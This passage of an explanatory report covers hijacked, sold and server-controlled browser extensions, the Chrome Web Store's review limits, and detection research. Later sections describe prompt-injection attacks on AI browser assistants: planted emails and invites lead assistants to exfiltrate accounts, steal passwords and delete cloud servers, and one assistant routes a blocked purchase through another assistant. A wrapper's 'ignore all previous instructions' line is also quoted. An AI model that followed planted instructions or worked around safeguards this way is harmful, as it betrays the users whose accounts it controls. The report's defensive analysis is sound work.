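The clearest evidence that the attackers targeted ChatGPT comes from two extensions that weren't AI assistants. The hijacked extensions downloaded settings that listed the websites to target, and ChatGPT was listed in the settings for both. The news site heise online published the settings for GraphQL Network Inspector, a tool for programmers, and DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) includes similar ones from a web address that imitated Internxt VPN. Sekoia's analysts assume that the attackers wanted to steal logins and OpenAI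 API keys, which are secret codes that let software use OpenAI's models at the key owner's expense.

LayerX discovered 16 ChatGPT add-ons that attackers used to try to steal people's logins. A stolen login can open years of old conversations, so the attackers may have been able to read some people's chats. The evidence doesn't show that anyone used the logins to read or copy conversations.

Cyberhaven later found ChatGPT settings on some of its customers' computers too. It reported in *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) that these settings prevented the malicious code from sending any data. Cyberhaven and Booz Allen Hamilton suspected that the settings had come by accident from another hijacked extension. Cyberhaven puts the share of affected machines at .0002%, but that would be less than one of 400,000 machines. It may have meant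 a fraction of .0002, which would be at most about 80 machines.

DomainTools thinks the attackers are more likely to be criminals than to work for a government. Some servers that were probably linked to the campaign had hosted fake login pages since February 2024, including one that seemed to imitate Facebook's tool for business accounts.

### When an extension changes owners

Buying an extension gives an attacker the same control as stealing the publisher's account, without having to trick anyone at the publisher. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that the developer of Page Ruler, a tool with some 400,000 downloads that measured images on web pages, had sold it a few years earlier. The new version checked whether the user was editing a website and, if so, silently added code to the page. This code put a malicious link on a health insurance company's site, where it could reach visitors who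 had never installed Page Ruler.

QuickLens, a more recent case, let people search images on their screen with Google Lens. According to The Hacker News (2026), its developer listed it for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. The store listing showed a new owner on February 1, 2026, and a hostile update followed on February 17.

The updated QuickLens still worked as an image search tool, but it also removed protections that websites use against injected code and checked an outside server every five minutes for new instructions. About 7,000 people had it installed. SC Media reports that the attackers used it to try to steal cryptocurrency, and that the extension had received a Featured badge, which the store gives to extensions it says meet its standards.

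ShotBird, the same developer's screenshot tool, had 800 users and also changed hands that February. Its new version showed a fake Chrome update that led Windows users to install a program that could steal passwords saved in the browser. The unexpected update request inside a web page was a warning sign that users could see.

There was some warning with QuickLens as well, because the owner's contact address on its store page changed 16 days before the hostile update. Few users return to the store page of an extension they already have, but an employer that kept a list of its approved extensions and their owners could have caught the change and blocked QuickLens in time. The update also requested new permissions, but Chrome would have interrupted users only if those permissions triggered a new warning.

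### When the publisher changes the purpose

The tracking library shows how an extension can become hostile without an attacker or a new owner. Palant says the developer of Visual Effects for Google Meet tried to make money from the extension by adding the library, which its makers marketed as an ad blocker, and later sold the extension to a company called Karma. People who used the extension to change how they looked in video calls had no obvious reason to expect it to record their browsing.

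Such changes are hard for users to notice, because the name, publisher and main features stay the same. An updated privacy policy may be the only public sign, as it was for people who already had Urban VPN. An employer can watch for an extension that starts contacting unfamiliar servers, but a publisher that sends the new data to its usual server would avoid that check.

A publisher can also use a silent update to make a hostile extension benign. According to The Hacker News, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that Urban VPN's developer released benign versions in January 2026, probably in response to the report on its data collection.

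### How outside code exposed Trust Wallet

Most software contains or depends on code that its publisher didn't write. Programmers often get ready-made JavaScript from npm, a huge public collection of code packages. In November 2025, attackers planted malicious code in some of those packages, in an outbreak known as Sha1-Hulud. Trust Wallet, which makes an extension for storing and sending cryptocurrency, was one of the companies affected.

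Trust Wallet believes the outbreak exposed secrets from its GitHub account. These secrets gave the attacker the extension's source code and a key for publishing to the Chrome Web Store. The company normally reviews and approves every release internally, but the key allowed the attacker to upload a version directly to the store (The Hacker News, 2025).

The attacker's version was designed to collect the data that controls people's wallets. Cybersecurity Help's *Trust Wallet links $8.5M browser extension hack to industry-wide Sha1-Hulud attack* dates the incident to December 24, exactly a year after the attack on Cyberhaven. It puts users' losses, which are rarely quantified for hijacked extensions, at roughly $8.5 million from more than 2,500 wallets.

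According to Trust Wallet, the tampered npm packages only exposed the publishing key, and the attacker didn't put any of them into the extension. The attack then worked much like the one on Cyberhaven. An attacker could instead change a package that an extension already includes. The publisher itself might then release the hostile code after its usual internal review.

Users could have checked their version number once the news was out. Trust Wallet's chief executive, Eowyn Chen, said that only people who had logged in with version 2.68 before 11 am UTC on December 26 were at risk, according to The Hacker News (2025). Before the news broke, the clearest sign was a new version in the store that nobody at Trust Wallet had approved, which was for the company to notice. Scammers later targeted the victims with fake compensation forms.

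### Socket's 19 extensions

In August 2026, the security company Socket reported 18 Chrome extensions and one Edge extension that delivered malicious code (Zanki, 2026, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*). The extensions mainly targeted cryptocurrency wallets and passwords. None of the 19 was an AI assistant, and the published findings don't mention stolen chatbot conversations.

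Socket attributes all 19 extensions to the same attacker. The table groups them by route, using the list in The Hacker News' *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Found With Wallet-Stealing and Crypto-Draining Code* (2026), with some names shortened.

| Route | Extensions |
|---|---|
| The attacker bought them from their owners (5) | Enable Right Click & Copy; RapidLens; QuickLens; Password Protect PDF; Allow Copy (Edge) |
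| The attacker built them, released them clean and added malicious code later (14) | PixelCheck; Creative Library; Website Traffic Checker; Site Signal; SEO Pulse Pro; Private Crypto News Reader; Blockfolio; Crypto Rates & Fiat Converter; Crypto Alerter; DeFi Pulse Tracker; Crypto Price Badge; Multi-Chain Explorer; LedgerLook; Meta & Facebook Ad Library Spy |

The 14 extensions were legitimate only in the sense that they worked and did no harm at first. That harmless period gave them time to gain users. Many of their names would have attracted cryptocurrency owners, whom the attacker wanted to rob.

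Enable Right Click & Copy, a purchased extension, had the largest audience. CyberInsider reports that it had around 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge when the malicious code arrived. The code could show fake recovery pages for two brands of hardware wallet, Ledger and Trezor, and steal login sessions for cryptocurrency exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance. It also recorded what people typed into password, email and text fields on any website. This could include questions to a chatbot, although chatbots weren't a stated target.

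An earlier stage of the campaign did use AI as bait. DomainTools' *Hidden Threats of Dual-Function Malware Found in Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes fake websites that led people to malicious extensions in the Chrome store, including one that used the name of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

For the five purchased extensions, a change of owner was again the first thing a user or employer could have noticed. The other 14 did not change owners. An employer that approved each extension individually would probably have refused a cryptocurrency price ticker but might have accepted one of the tools for checking website traffic.

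The extensions were gone from both stores by early September, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). Users still had to remove the installed copies themselves.

### What has changed for publisher accounts

Google announced in 2021 that publishers of Chrome extensions would have to use two-step verification (Perrigo, 2021, *Google is coming down on spammy Chrome extensions*). XDA Developers expected this to reduce the hacking of developer accounts. Two-step verification helps when someone steals a password, but Cyberhaven's attackers got around it by getting an employee to approve an application.

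The most relevant change since then came in May 2025, when publishers gained the option to give the store a public key and have it reject any upload they haven't signed with the matching private key. With this option on, access to the account is no longer enough to publish a new version. In the Cyberhaven attack, the attacker would have had to steal the private key as well as get the application approved.

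The option is voluntary, however. It had existed for seven months when the attacker published the hostile version of Trust Wallet, so either the company hadn't turned it on or the attacker also had the private key. If a publisher keeps the private key with its other secrets, an attacker could steal them all at once.

In October 2025, Google introduced a new version of the interface that software uses to publish to the Chrome Web Store. Developers discussing it in *PSA: Introducing a new Chrome Web Store API* (2025) mention support for service accounts, which are logins for software rather than people. These accounts may help publishers reduce the number of employees whose personal accounts can release an update.

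Cyberhaven's security team now has to approve any outside application that requests access to an employee's Google account, and it receives the store's notice whenever a new version of the extension appears. The company also ended its developers' permanent access to the store. It complained that the store offered publishers very few security controls, and planned to host the extension itself.

Attackers still target publishers in much the same way. VPNCentral's *Fake Chrome Web Store Copyright Notices Target Extension Developers* describes messages that imitate the store to steal Google logins. It advises developers to ignore the links in such messages and open the store's dashboard directly, where a real notice should appear. Neither this advice nor the signing option protects users if a publisher sells the extension, since the seller can give the new owner both the account and the private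 key.

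## What do the browser stores check, and why did bad extensions pass?

Google reviews every extension before it appears in the Chrome Web Store, and reviews each update. Bad extensions often pass because reviewers see only the code in the package, while the harm comes from a later update or from what the publisher's server does with the data. Google has less excuse for letting a copy of a removed extension back into the store within two weeks, or for giving a Featured badge to an extension that requested access to every website without using it.

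### How Google reviews a Chrome extension

Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* says that reviewers use both automated and manual checks, and that every submission goes through the same system no matter how long its developer has been publishing. Google's *Check on your review status* adds that every submission gets an automated review and some also get a manual one, especially if the extension requests sensitive permissions. Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks.

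Google lists four signals that may lead to a closer review: a new developer, a new extension, a request for dangerous permissions and a significant change to the code. Reviews also take longer if an extension requests access to all websites or contains a lot of code. Reviewers have to check that the extension needs each permission and uses it appropriately. Google bans obfuscated code, which developers deliberately make hard to understand. It allows minified code, which developers compress to make it load faster, although it is also harder to review.

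An AI assistant that works on any page will set off some of these signals whether or not its publisher is honest. Attackers may also try to avoid them. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that malicious extensions often listed many individual Google addresses instead of requesting access to all websites, and suggests that this may have been a way to escape in-depth review.

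Stores review updates too, but the reviewer has to find the change that matters. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) compares successive versions of an extension called DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant. The first two versions were harmless, but the third contacted a malicious server. The developer had also re-obfuscated the 8,000-line background script, which hid the important change among many meaningless ones. The extension had only about 350 installs, but a sister product that used the same techniques stayed in the store for about three months.

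Google re-examines published extensions periodically, and sometimes after users report a problem. The consequences depend on how serious it considers the violation.

| Violation | In the store | In users' browsers |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The extension stays, and the publisher typically gets 7 to 30 days to fix it | No change and no notice |
| More serious | Google removes the extension, but the publisher can submit a corrected version | No change at first; after several weeks, Chrome disables it and notifies the user, who can turn it back on |
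| Malware or another extreme violation | Google removes the extension and may suspend the publisher's account | Chrome disables it, and the user cannot turn it back on |

The label therefore matters to people who already have the extension. If Google treats copying conversations as an ordinary policy violation, the extension can keep running for weeks after it leaves the store.

Google doesn't seem to apply the labels consistently. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) reports groups of almost identical wallpaper extensions in which Google had removed some for minor violations, some for ordinary violations and some as malware.

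### The rules on collecting and selling data

Chrome's single-purpose rule is meant to stop a publisher from bundling unrelated functions into one extension. The Limited Use policy restricts what the publisher may do with the data it collects. It bans selling the data to data brokers, but it also contains the exception that Urban VPN's critics accused its owner of exploiting. Google's *Program Policies* also require a publisher that handles user data to post a privacy policy naming everyone it shares the data with.

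The store relies heavily on what publishers report about themselves. When Google introduced the system, SecurityWeek reported that publishers fill in a form about the data they collect and certify that they comply with Limited Use, and that the store displays their answers. A statement on a store page about not selling data is therefore the publisher's promise and doesn't mean Google has confirmed it.

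Google tightened these rules effective August 1, 2026. According to Google, an extension may now collect only data strictly necessary for its disclosed single purpose. Its publisher must prominently disclose all data collection, even when it is closely related to that purpose, and must tell users if the extension's data practices change after installation. Google also banned extensions designed to bypass the safety guardrails of AI services.

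If a VPN extension started copying chatbot conversations today, as Urban VPN's did in July 2025, its publisher would have to tell existing users. It would also have to explain why a tool for hiding users' locations needs their conversations. It might describe a broader purpose, such as keeping people safe online. The new rules make it easier for Google to justify removing such an extension once someone discovers the copying, but reviewers still can't see what happens on the publisher's server.

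### What the Featured badge certified

Google's launch announcement, *Find great extensions with new Chrome Web Store badges*, said the badge was for extensions that followed technical best practices and met a high standard of user experience and design. Chrome team members evaluated each extension by hand. In its guidance for developers, Google called badges "an added signal of quality and trust" and said they might improve an extension's search ranking.

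The badge thus mainly reflected how well an extension was built. The publisher of a well-designed sidebar can still sell what people type into it, and Urban VPN had the badge while it was copying conversations. The badge was also no evidence of how a future owner would behave. The developer who sold QuickLens, the image search tool that became malicious in February 2026, had published several other extensions, and The Hacker News reports that all of them had received the badge.

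In August, Bay (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store updates* that Google would remove the badge later in the year. Bay's stated reason was that stricter standards for all extensions had made it a less meaningful sign of relative quality. The announcement doesn't mention the harmful extensions that had carried the badge.

Google wants people to rely on star ratings instead, and has changed them to emphasise recent reviews. That might help if an extension starts showing advertisements after it is sold, since users would notice and complain. It will help less if the extension copies conversations, because users can't see that happening. Among rated extensions, Hsu and colleagues found a median rating of 4.997 out of 5 for those removed for malware and 5 for benign ones. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews*, the company doesn't verify that ratings and reviews are authentic.

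### What the ban on outside code cannot reach

Before Manifest V3, an extension could pass review and then download new code from its publisher's server. Reviewers had never seen that code, and the publisher could change it at any time. Manifest V3 requires the package to contain all the extension's code. As Seetharam and colleagues explain, it also stops an extension from assembling new code out of text while it runs, which would have been an easy way around that requirement.

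This closed a gap, but extensions still need to communicate with servers. They can receive settings, answers from a language model and ordinary web pages. They can also send data out, and the server's owner decides what happens to it.

Seetharam and colleagues describe a fake extension called Perplexity Search that needed very little code. It changed the browser's search setting so that questions typed into the address bar went to its operator's server, which recorded them and then forwarded the user to the real Perplexity. The user got the expected answer, so had no reason to suspect anything. Perplexity's official extension uses the same setting legitimately. A reviewer could have noticed the unfamiliar web address in the package, but the package didn't show what the server did with the questions.

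### AiFrame

The clearest example of extensions controlled from a server is AiFrame, LayerX's name for a campaign of about 30 supposed AI assistants for Chrome. Kahllon's *AiFrame* reported in February 2026 that they shared the same code, permissions and servers, although they appeared unrelated and had names such as Gemini AI Sidebar, ChatGPT Translate and Grok Chatbot. Several had the Featured badge. LayerX put the total at more than 260,000 users, counting a removed extension and its replacement separately.

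The extension that LayerX analysed in detail covered the user's screen with a frame, which is a web page displayed inside another page. The frame came from the operator's server but looked like the extension's own interface. When the frame sent a request, the extension extracted the text of the page the user had open and sent it to the frame. The extension could also transcribe the user's speech if the browser allowed it to use the microphone.

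Reviewers could see from the package that the extension could read pages and pass them to a frame, but not when the operator would ask for a page or what would happen to the text. The operator could change both without submitting an update. The design may have complied with the letter of Manifest V3, since the code that read the tabs was in the package and the outside material was technically a web page.

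Fifteen of the extensions, including some that weren't marketed as email tools, contained identical code for reading Gmail. They read the messages on the screen and sometimes drafts. When the user asked for a summary or a suggested reply, the text went to the operator's servers.

An honest email assistant does much the same, and Kahllon doesn't show that anyone read or sold the messages. There is stronger evidence of deception, because the extensions used the names of well-known AI products and hid their common origin, and the website behind them had no working features and named no owner. Users therefore had good reason not to trust these extensions with their email, even though nobody outside the operation knows what happened to it.

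Google removed one of the bad extensions, Gemini AI Sidebar, from its store on February 6, 2025. On February 20, an extension with the same code, permissions and servers appeared there under the name AI Sidebar, and it went on to gain 50,000 users. The ban on outside code can't explain why the copy passed, and a comparison with recently removed extensions should have caught it.

DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* (2026) found the operation still active in April. One extension from LayerX's list, originally called Google Gemini, was still in the store as AI Agent. A related extension, AI Chat to PDF, did save Gemini conversations as documents, but it also put an invisible frame from an outside server into pages. The operator could use this frame to demand payment for Gemini, which Google offers free. The extension also labelled each message in a conversation, and DomainTools suspects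 this was preparation for copying the messages.

The newest extension that DomainTools linked to the campaign imitated Google's Authenticator, an app that generates login codes. It was listed in the store as published on April 2, and by April 24 it had a Featured badge and more than 30,000 downloads. It requested access to all websites, but its code didn't use that access. DomainTools believes the operator was planning a hostile update, which could be installed without a new permission request.

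That is an inference about the future, and when DomainTools examined the extension, it hadn't done anything comparable to what the other two had done. The unused permission was still a reason to reject it. According to Google's documentation, reviewers are responsible for checking that an extension needs the permissions it requests, and an extension that generates login codes doesn't need to read web pages.

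DomainTools argues that Google has the AI capability to find such extensions and should use it. The argument is persuasive for an unused permission or an invisible frame, because the evidence is in the extension's package. It is less persuasive for a wrapper whose publisher misuses text after receiving it.

### How long harmful extensions stay in the store

Two large studies found that malicious extensions typically stayed in the Chrome Web Store for most of a year or longer. Both studies used Google's labels to identify which extensions were malicious.

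Hsu and colleagues examined 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. One, TeleApp, had gone unchanged for eight and a half years before its removal.

Moreno and colleagues crawled the store every day for four years, until March 2024, and collected 366,617 extensions. They estimated that Google took a median of 282 days to remove malware and 743 days to remove extensions with ordinary policy violations, counting from the release of the offending version. Of the extensions that Google eventually took down, it removed only 13% within a month.

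Hsu and colleagues treat their average as a minimum, because an extension might already have been malicious before its last update. But the estimate could also be too high for some extensions, because an operator who controlled an extension from a server could have made it malicious years after its last update. Neither study can identify the day users were first at risk.

Both studies also looked for copies. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot tools with identical background scripts. Google removed three of them for policy violations on three different dates between January and March 2023, though none had changed in that time. The researchers concluded that reviewers were not using code similarity to find related extensions. AI Sidebar's return two years later suggests that the problem persisted.

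Moreno and colleagues estimate that 86% of the extensions in their groups of likely violators were republished versions of extensions Google had taken down. They identified these groups with software that compares extensions' behaviour, which was correct on about 83% of 220 test pairs. Wallpaper extensions for new tabs made up 83% of the largest groups, so the 86% estimate mostly reflects repetitive junk. Google did not prohibit such repetition until June 2021, so some of these extensions broke no rule when they first appeared.

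These numbers don't measure the share of malicious submissions that Google catches. Researchers can study only the extensions that reached the store, and Google may reject many others before that point. Even if it blocked 99 out of 100 malicious submissions, the rest could stay in the store for 282 days.

In an April 2026 *PSA* on a developers' forum, Google's store team apologised for review delays caused by a surge of new extensions. Review times were back to normal by August, according to Bay. Google also introduced a limit on the number of extensions per publisher, which starts at two and rises with factors such as quality and usage.

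The limit should hinder publishers like the one Hsu and colleagues found, which had 1,041 extensions removed for malware. It would probably have done less to stop AiFrame, because LayerX linked that campaign's roughly 30 extensions to more than 20 email addresses. Publishers can also keep any extensions they published before the limit took effect.

### Why automated detection is difficult

Detection software that works well on known malicious extensions can do poorly on new ones. In *It's not Easy*, Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025) trained three detection programs on extensions that Google had removed as malware and on others that had stayed in the store. The programs learned from features such as an extension's size, number of files, code structure and how many other extensions its developer had published.

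The best program classified 98% of the test extensions correctly. It caught 95.4% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. But about a tenth of the test extensions were malicious, which is probably far more than in the store as a whole.

Suppose 10,000 new extensions arrive and 100 of them are malicious. With the same error rates, the program would catch about 95 of the 100 and also flag about 128 harmless ones. More than half of its warnings would be wrong, even though it would still be about 98% accurate.

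The best program did worse on newer extensions than its earlier error rate implied. The researchers ran it on about 30,000 extensions published or updated in 2023. At the earlier rate, it should have wrongly flagged around 390, but it flagged 2,965 in total. All three programs agreed in flagging 1,131 extensions. The researchers analysed 200 of these by hand and judged 40 to be malicious. Google had meanwhile removed another 28 for malware, bringing the confirmed total to 68 extensions with more than 13 million users.

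Even a careful human review left room for disagreement about what "malicious" means. Of the 40 extensions, 22 sent the user's internet address, operating system and a unique identifier to outside servers. That is objectionable if done secretly, but much less serious than stealing logins for popular websites, which six of the others did.

The researchers attribute the false alarms to concept drift, meaning that the extensions changed over time and no longer resembled the ones the programs had learned from. VirusTotal, which runs files through more than 70 antivirus products, flagged only 293 of the 7,140 extensions that Google had already identified as malware.

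Combining several kinds of evidence can work better, at least when people check the results. Seetharam and colleagues, of Palo Alto Networks, examined 5,551 extensions from 2025 with AI terms in their names or descriptions. They considered each extension's code, the servers it contacted, its behavior while running and its developer's history, then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. They found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had reported.

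The researchers' list of malicious AI products contains only about a dozen from their own work, and their other finds included things like a Pokémon-themed mouse cursor, so the results don't show that 154 out of 5,551 AI assistants were malicious. The researchers also don't report how many harmless extensions their method flagged before the manual review, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of Rosenzweig and colleagues' programs.

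Olsson (2026), in *Time Is of the Essence*, proposes finding related malicious extensions by grouping extensions that receive updates at similar times. Investigators often start from one malicious extension and look for others with the same code, servers or developer details, but organised groups increasingly vary all of these. An operator who runs 30 extensions may give each a different name and server but still update them all on the same afternoon.

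Google might do better than these studies did. It has information about publisher accounts that outside researchers lack, and Rosenzweig and colleagues used data from 2023 and fairly simple programs. Current AI models are much better at reading code, but they would still be limited to the evidence in the extension.

### How Edge and Firefox compare

Chrome's store had nearly 200,000 extensions in December 2025, while Firefox's had fewer than 57,000 and Edge's had fewer than 28,000, according to *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026). Edge users can also install extensions from the Chrome store, which means many of them depend on Google's review as well as Microsoft's.

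Chaudhry and colleagues looked for extensions that Google had removed from Chrome's store as malware but were still available for Edge. They compared the code of the Chrome and Edge versions and manually checked the closest matches. They confirmed 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, that were still in the Edge store in March 2025. These had remained there for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions.

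One malicious extension was a free screen recorder advertised to privacy-conscious users. It copied their Facebook cookies and sent them to an outside server every two days. Google removed the Chrome version in August 2024, but the Edge version stayed available for more than a year and received two updates, both of which kept the malicious code.

In December 2025, the researchers reported seven extensions to Microsoft. Within a day, Microsoft confirmed that five were malicious and removed them. This suggests the Edge team could recognise the problem easily once someone pointed it out. Checking Google's public list of removals could have revealed many of these extensions much earlier.

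Google's record isn't entirely reassuring either. Chaudhry and colleagues identified 104 Chrome extensions that had returned to the store and had been removed for malware at some point. Some may have returned because Google made a mistake or the developer fixed the problem, but the public labels don't distinguish these cases.

It is hard to tell whether Firefox does better. Mozilla's rules on sending data are more explicit than Chrome's, but neither Mozilla nor Microsoft publishes its reasons for removing extensions, so outsiders can't calculate how long malware lasts in their stores. Google gives no reason for 72% of the extensions that have left Chrome's store, though developers may have withdrawn some of those themselves. Google still discloses more than Mozilla or Microsoft, which is partly why most of the research and bad news is about Chrome.

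### Can a reviewer tell an honest wrapper from a dishonest one?

A store reviewer sometimes can't tell a bad extension from a good one, because the two may use identical code. For example, one publisher may delete an email after summarising it while another sells a copy, and that difference exists only on the publishers' servers.

Seetharam and colleagues' account of Supersonic AI shows how hard it can be to tell data theft from normal operation. The extension, which had 26 users, offered to summarise emails and draft replies in Gmail and Outlook. When someone clicked "Generate reply", it sent the whole email thread to a server whose address matched the product's name. The researchers call this data theft, but an AI assistant has to send the text to a model somewhere, and they acknowledge that the extension moved data between its parts in the usual way.

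The researchers objected more strongly to the summaries. Supersonic automatically sent each email to its server as soon as the user opened it. In one test, the email contained a LinkedIn verification code, and the researchers concluded that an attacker could use it to take over the account. They didn't show that anyone had done so. A developer might have chosen automatic summaries for convenience without considering login codes, which would be careless but not malicious.

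A reviewer can reasonably object to automatic sending without deciding what the developer intended, because the behaviour is visible and the test in Google's August 2026 rules is whether the collection is strictly necessary. The publisher would probably answer that the product's purpose is to provide instant summaries. The reviewer would then have to decide whether saving the user a click justifies sending every email.

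Evidence outside the code can also help reviewers spot bad extensions. AiFrame's false names and nonfunctional website were suspicious regardless of what its servers did with email. But relying on such evidence favours established companies. A student releasing a first email assistant from an unknown web address may look much like an attacker, while Urban VPN had a known publisher, millions of users and a Featured badge.

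Google could reject every assistant that sends page text to its publisher's own server. This would have stopped Supersonic and the AiFrame extensions, but also removed nine of the ten mainstream assistants that Vekaria and colleagues audited.

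## How do extensions expose a language model to instructions the user never gave?

Instructions the user never wrote can reach an AI assistant from a page it reads, from the wrapper extension that passes on the user's question, or from another extension in the same browser. In an August 2026 demonstration, researchers used planted text to make five well-known assistants act against their users. In a September demonstration, a different team used one hostile extension to take over AI features in five products.

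The routes differ mainly in who has to be dishonest.

| Route | What reaches the assistant | Who must be dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Instructions in a page, email or calendar invitation | Whoever wrote the text |
| A wrapper's hidden instructions | Directions that the wrapper adds to the user's question | Nobody in normal use; the publisher or a hijacker if the directions work against the user |
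| Commands from another extension | A command that seems to come from the user or from the assistant's own company | Whoever controls the other extension |

### What planted text did to five assistants

Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes attacks that the security company Zenity demonstrated at the Black Hat USA security conference. The targets were Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, Perplexity's browser Comet and OpenAI's browser Atlas, which was about to close. In each case, the attacker only had to get the assistant to read ordinary-looking content.

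In the attack on Claude, the user asked for a summary of an inbox that contained one email prepared by the attacker. The attack copied the contents of the Gmail account, shared the user's whole Google Drive with the attacker, and took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. It worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Notebookcheck doesn't explain whether Claude failed to ask or the user approved a misleading request. Anthropic could fix a failure to ask, but it would have more trouble protecting users who approve requests without understanding them.

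An attacker needed only a calendar invitation to attack Comet. The assistant reached files on the computer and used the 1Password extension, a password manager the user had left unlocked. The attacker got every stored password, and the user lost access to them. The assistant could operate the extension as the user would, so the attack didn't depend on 1Password's publisher being dishonest.

In one demonstration, Atlas followed a link under a popular social media post and then sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp account. In another, it filled an Amazon cart and replaced the delivery address with the attacker's. OpenAI's protections blocked the checkout, so Atlas prompted Amazon's assistant, Rufus, to place the order on the user's credit card. Blocking an action may therefore achieve little if the assistant can prompt another system to do it.

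Some other attacks destroyed data or went beyond the browser. Gemini deleted running servers in the user's Amazon cloud account, and Copilot corrupted a whole database. Both products restricted access to programs on the user's own computer, but Zenity got around the restrictions. The researchers gained remote control of the entire computer through Comet. Most people don't run cloud servers or databases, but software developers often do, and they are also likely to try these assistants.

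Zenity also planted false entries in the browsing history, which an assistant would later treat as facts about the user. The entries don't expire, so they could affect the assistant's answers until the user cleared the history.

Notebookcheck's statement that the victim "never clicks anything" describes the attack on Comet well, but the Claude user had to ask for a summary. The difference is small in practice, because people install these assistants largely for summaries.

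Zenity told all five companies about its findings before the talk. Some released patches, while others declined to, saying the behaviour was intended. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to files, and Zenity got around the fix twice.

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, doesn't think companies can solve the problem with patches. He told Forkast that AI browsers dismantle the same-origin policy, a long-standing security rule that stops one website from reading another. For example, the rule keeps a random page from seeing the bank account a person has open in the next tab. An assistant that reads both tabs can carry information or instructions between them without breaking the rule, because the user has given it access to both.

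### How often does planted text succeed?

Zenity's demonstrations show what a skilled attacker can do, but not how often such an attack would work. To estimate that, the assistant's maker can test it with many planted instructions and count how many the model follows.

When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension with users in August 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. That November, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer protections, which it acknowledged was still a meaningful risk. Those models are now old, so the figures record early progress and don't give the rate for today's assistants.

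A success rate of 1% means that one in a hundred deliberate attacks hijacks the assistant, not one in a hundred emails, since nearly all emails contain no planted instructions. If an attacker sends a prepared email to 1,000 people who all ask their assistants for a summary, the attacker gets into ten accounts at that rate. The attacker can also study the failures and write a better email, so a rate measured on past attacks may underestimate how often future ones succeed.

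Zenity's successful attacks came about nine months after Anthropic reported the 1% rate. The two findings are compatible because some attacks can succeed often even when the average rate is low. Zenity also demonstrated chains of actions across several accounts, which an average from separate tests may not reflect.

Claude in Chrome left its test phase about three weeks after Zenity's talk. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the extension available on all paid plans, with built-in defences against prompt injection. It is unclear whether those defences would stop the attacks Zenity showed.

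### Do third-party wrappers have the same protection?

All of these results concern assistants from model companies or browser makers, not third-party wrappers such as Sider, Monica or Merlin. Vekaria and colleagues included wrappers in their audit, but recorded what the wrappers sent and didn't test whether these tools would follow instructions planted in pages. There seem to be no published injection rates for popular wrappers.

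A wrapper may be less safe than the model behind it. A publisher that uses Claude gets whatever resistance Anthropic has trained into the model, but it doesn't automatically get the protections Anthropic built into its own extension, such as the safety check that reviews Claude's actions in the browser. The publisher would have to build something similar, and a small company with a free product may not have the money or expertise.

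Several of the audited wrappers also used a small, cheap model by default, which may be worse than the largest models at resisting planted text. However, nobody has shown this for these products, and publishers could have switched models since the audit.

Many wrappers, however, can do much less than the assistants Zenity attacked. An extension that only returns text can't share a Google Drive, whatever instructions a page contains. Even with weak protections, it may be safer than a well-protected assistant that can take actions. The riskiest wrapper would be one that fills in forms and clicks buttons but relies entirely on the model to detect an attack.

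### The instructions a wrapper adds

A wrapper can also add its own instructions, so that the model receives the user's short question surrounded by text the user never sees. Vekaria and colleagues recorded such instructions from four extensions: Harpa, TinaMind, Sider and ChatGPT for Google.

Most of this text is mundane. ChatGPT for Google instructed the model to act as a helpful search assistant, and Sider instructed it to use simple and clear language. TinaMind named the model Tina and gave it the date, time and time zone, which help it interpret a question about "today". Harpa instructed the model never to make things up and to cite links where it could.

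These added instructions partly explain why two wrappers can give different answers to the same question even if they use the same model. Publishers can also choose different values for temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A user may blame the model for a poor answer caused by instructions they can't see.

Other additions are harder to justify. Harpa included the user's name and location, which could reach the model company even when they had nothing to do with the question. When a user asked about a page, Harpa also told the model to avoid describing the context as incomplete. The publisher may have wanted to spare users repeated disclaimers. But if the extension had failed to capture part of the page, this instruction could hide the gap from the user. For example, if a contract's paragraph about a cancellation fee never reached the model, a user who asked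 whether there was a fee might get a confident no.

Publishers can have honest reasons for using a wrapper to add instructions, and the audit doesn't show any of the four using them to deceive. But a publisher could use the same mechanism to tell the model to recommend an advertiser's products, and so could an attacker who hijacked the extension. Users would be unlikely to notice, because they see only their own question and a final answer that looks like any other.

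#### How a wrapper can make planted text more dangerous

In its recorded request for a page summary, Harpa first told the model to ignore all previous instructions. Vekaria and colleagues interpret this as a defence against users who try to persuade the model to break its rules. The instruction could do little against prompt injection from the page, because the page's text came after it.

Harpa and TinaMind placed the page's text in the same block as their own directions, separated only by a label such as "web page content". Sider's request for summaries used quotation marks to separate the two. None of the instructions recorded for the four extensions included a warning that a page might contain commands the model should not follow.

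Developers train language models to give a user's request more authority than text from a web page, but the model relies on the surrounding software to mark which is which. If an extension sends the page as part of its own instructions, the model may give text planted there more authority than it would in the model company's own product.

The publishers may have had other protections on their servers, which the audit couldn't detect. They may also have rewritten their instructions since early 2025. The recorded text is still a reason for concern about wrappers in general, because a publisher can weaken a model's defences through careless formatting alone.

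### One extension taking over five products

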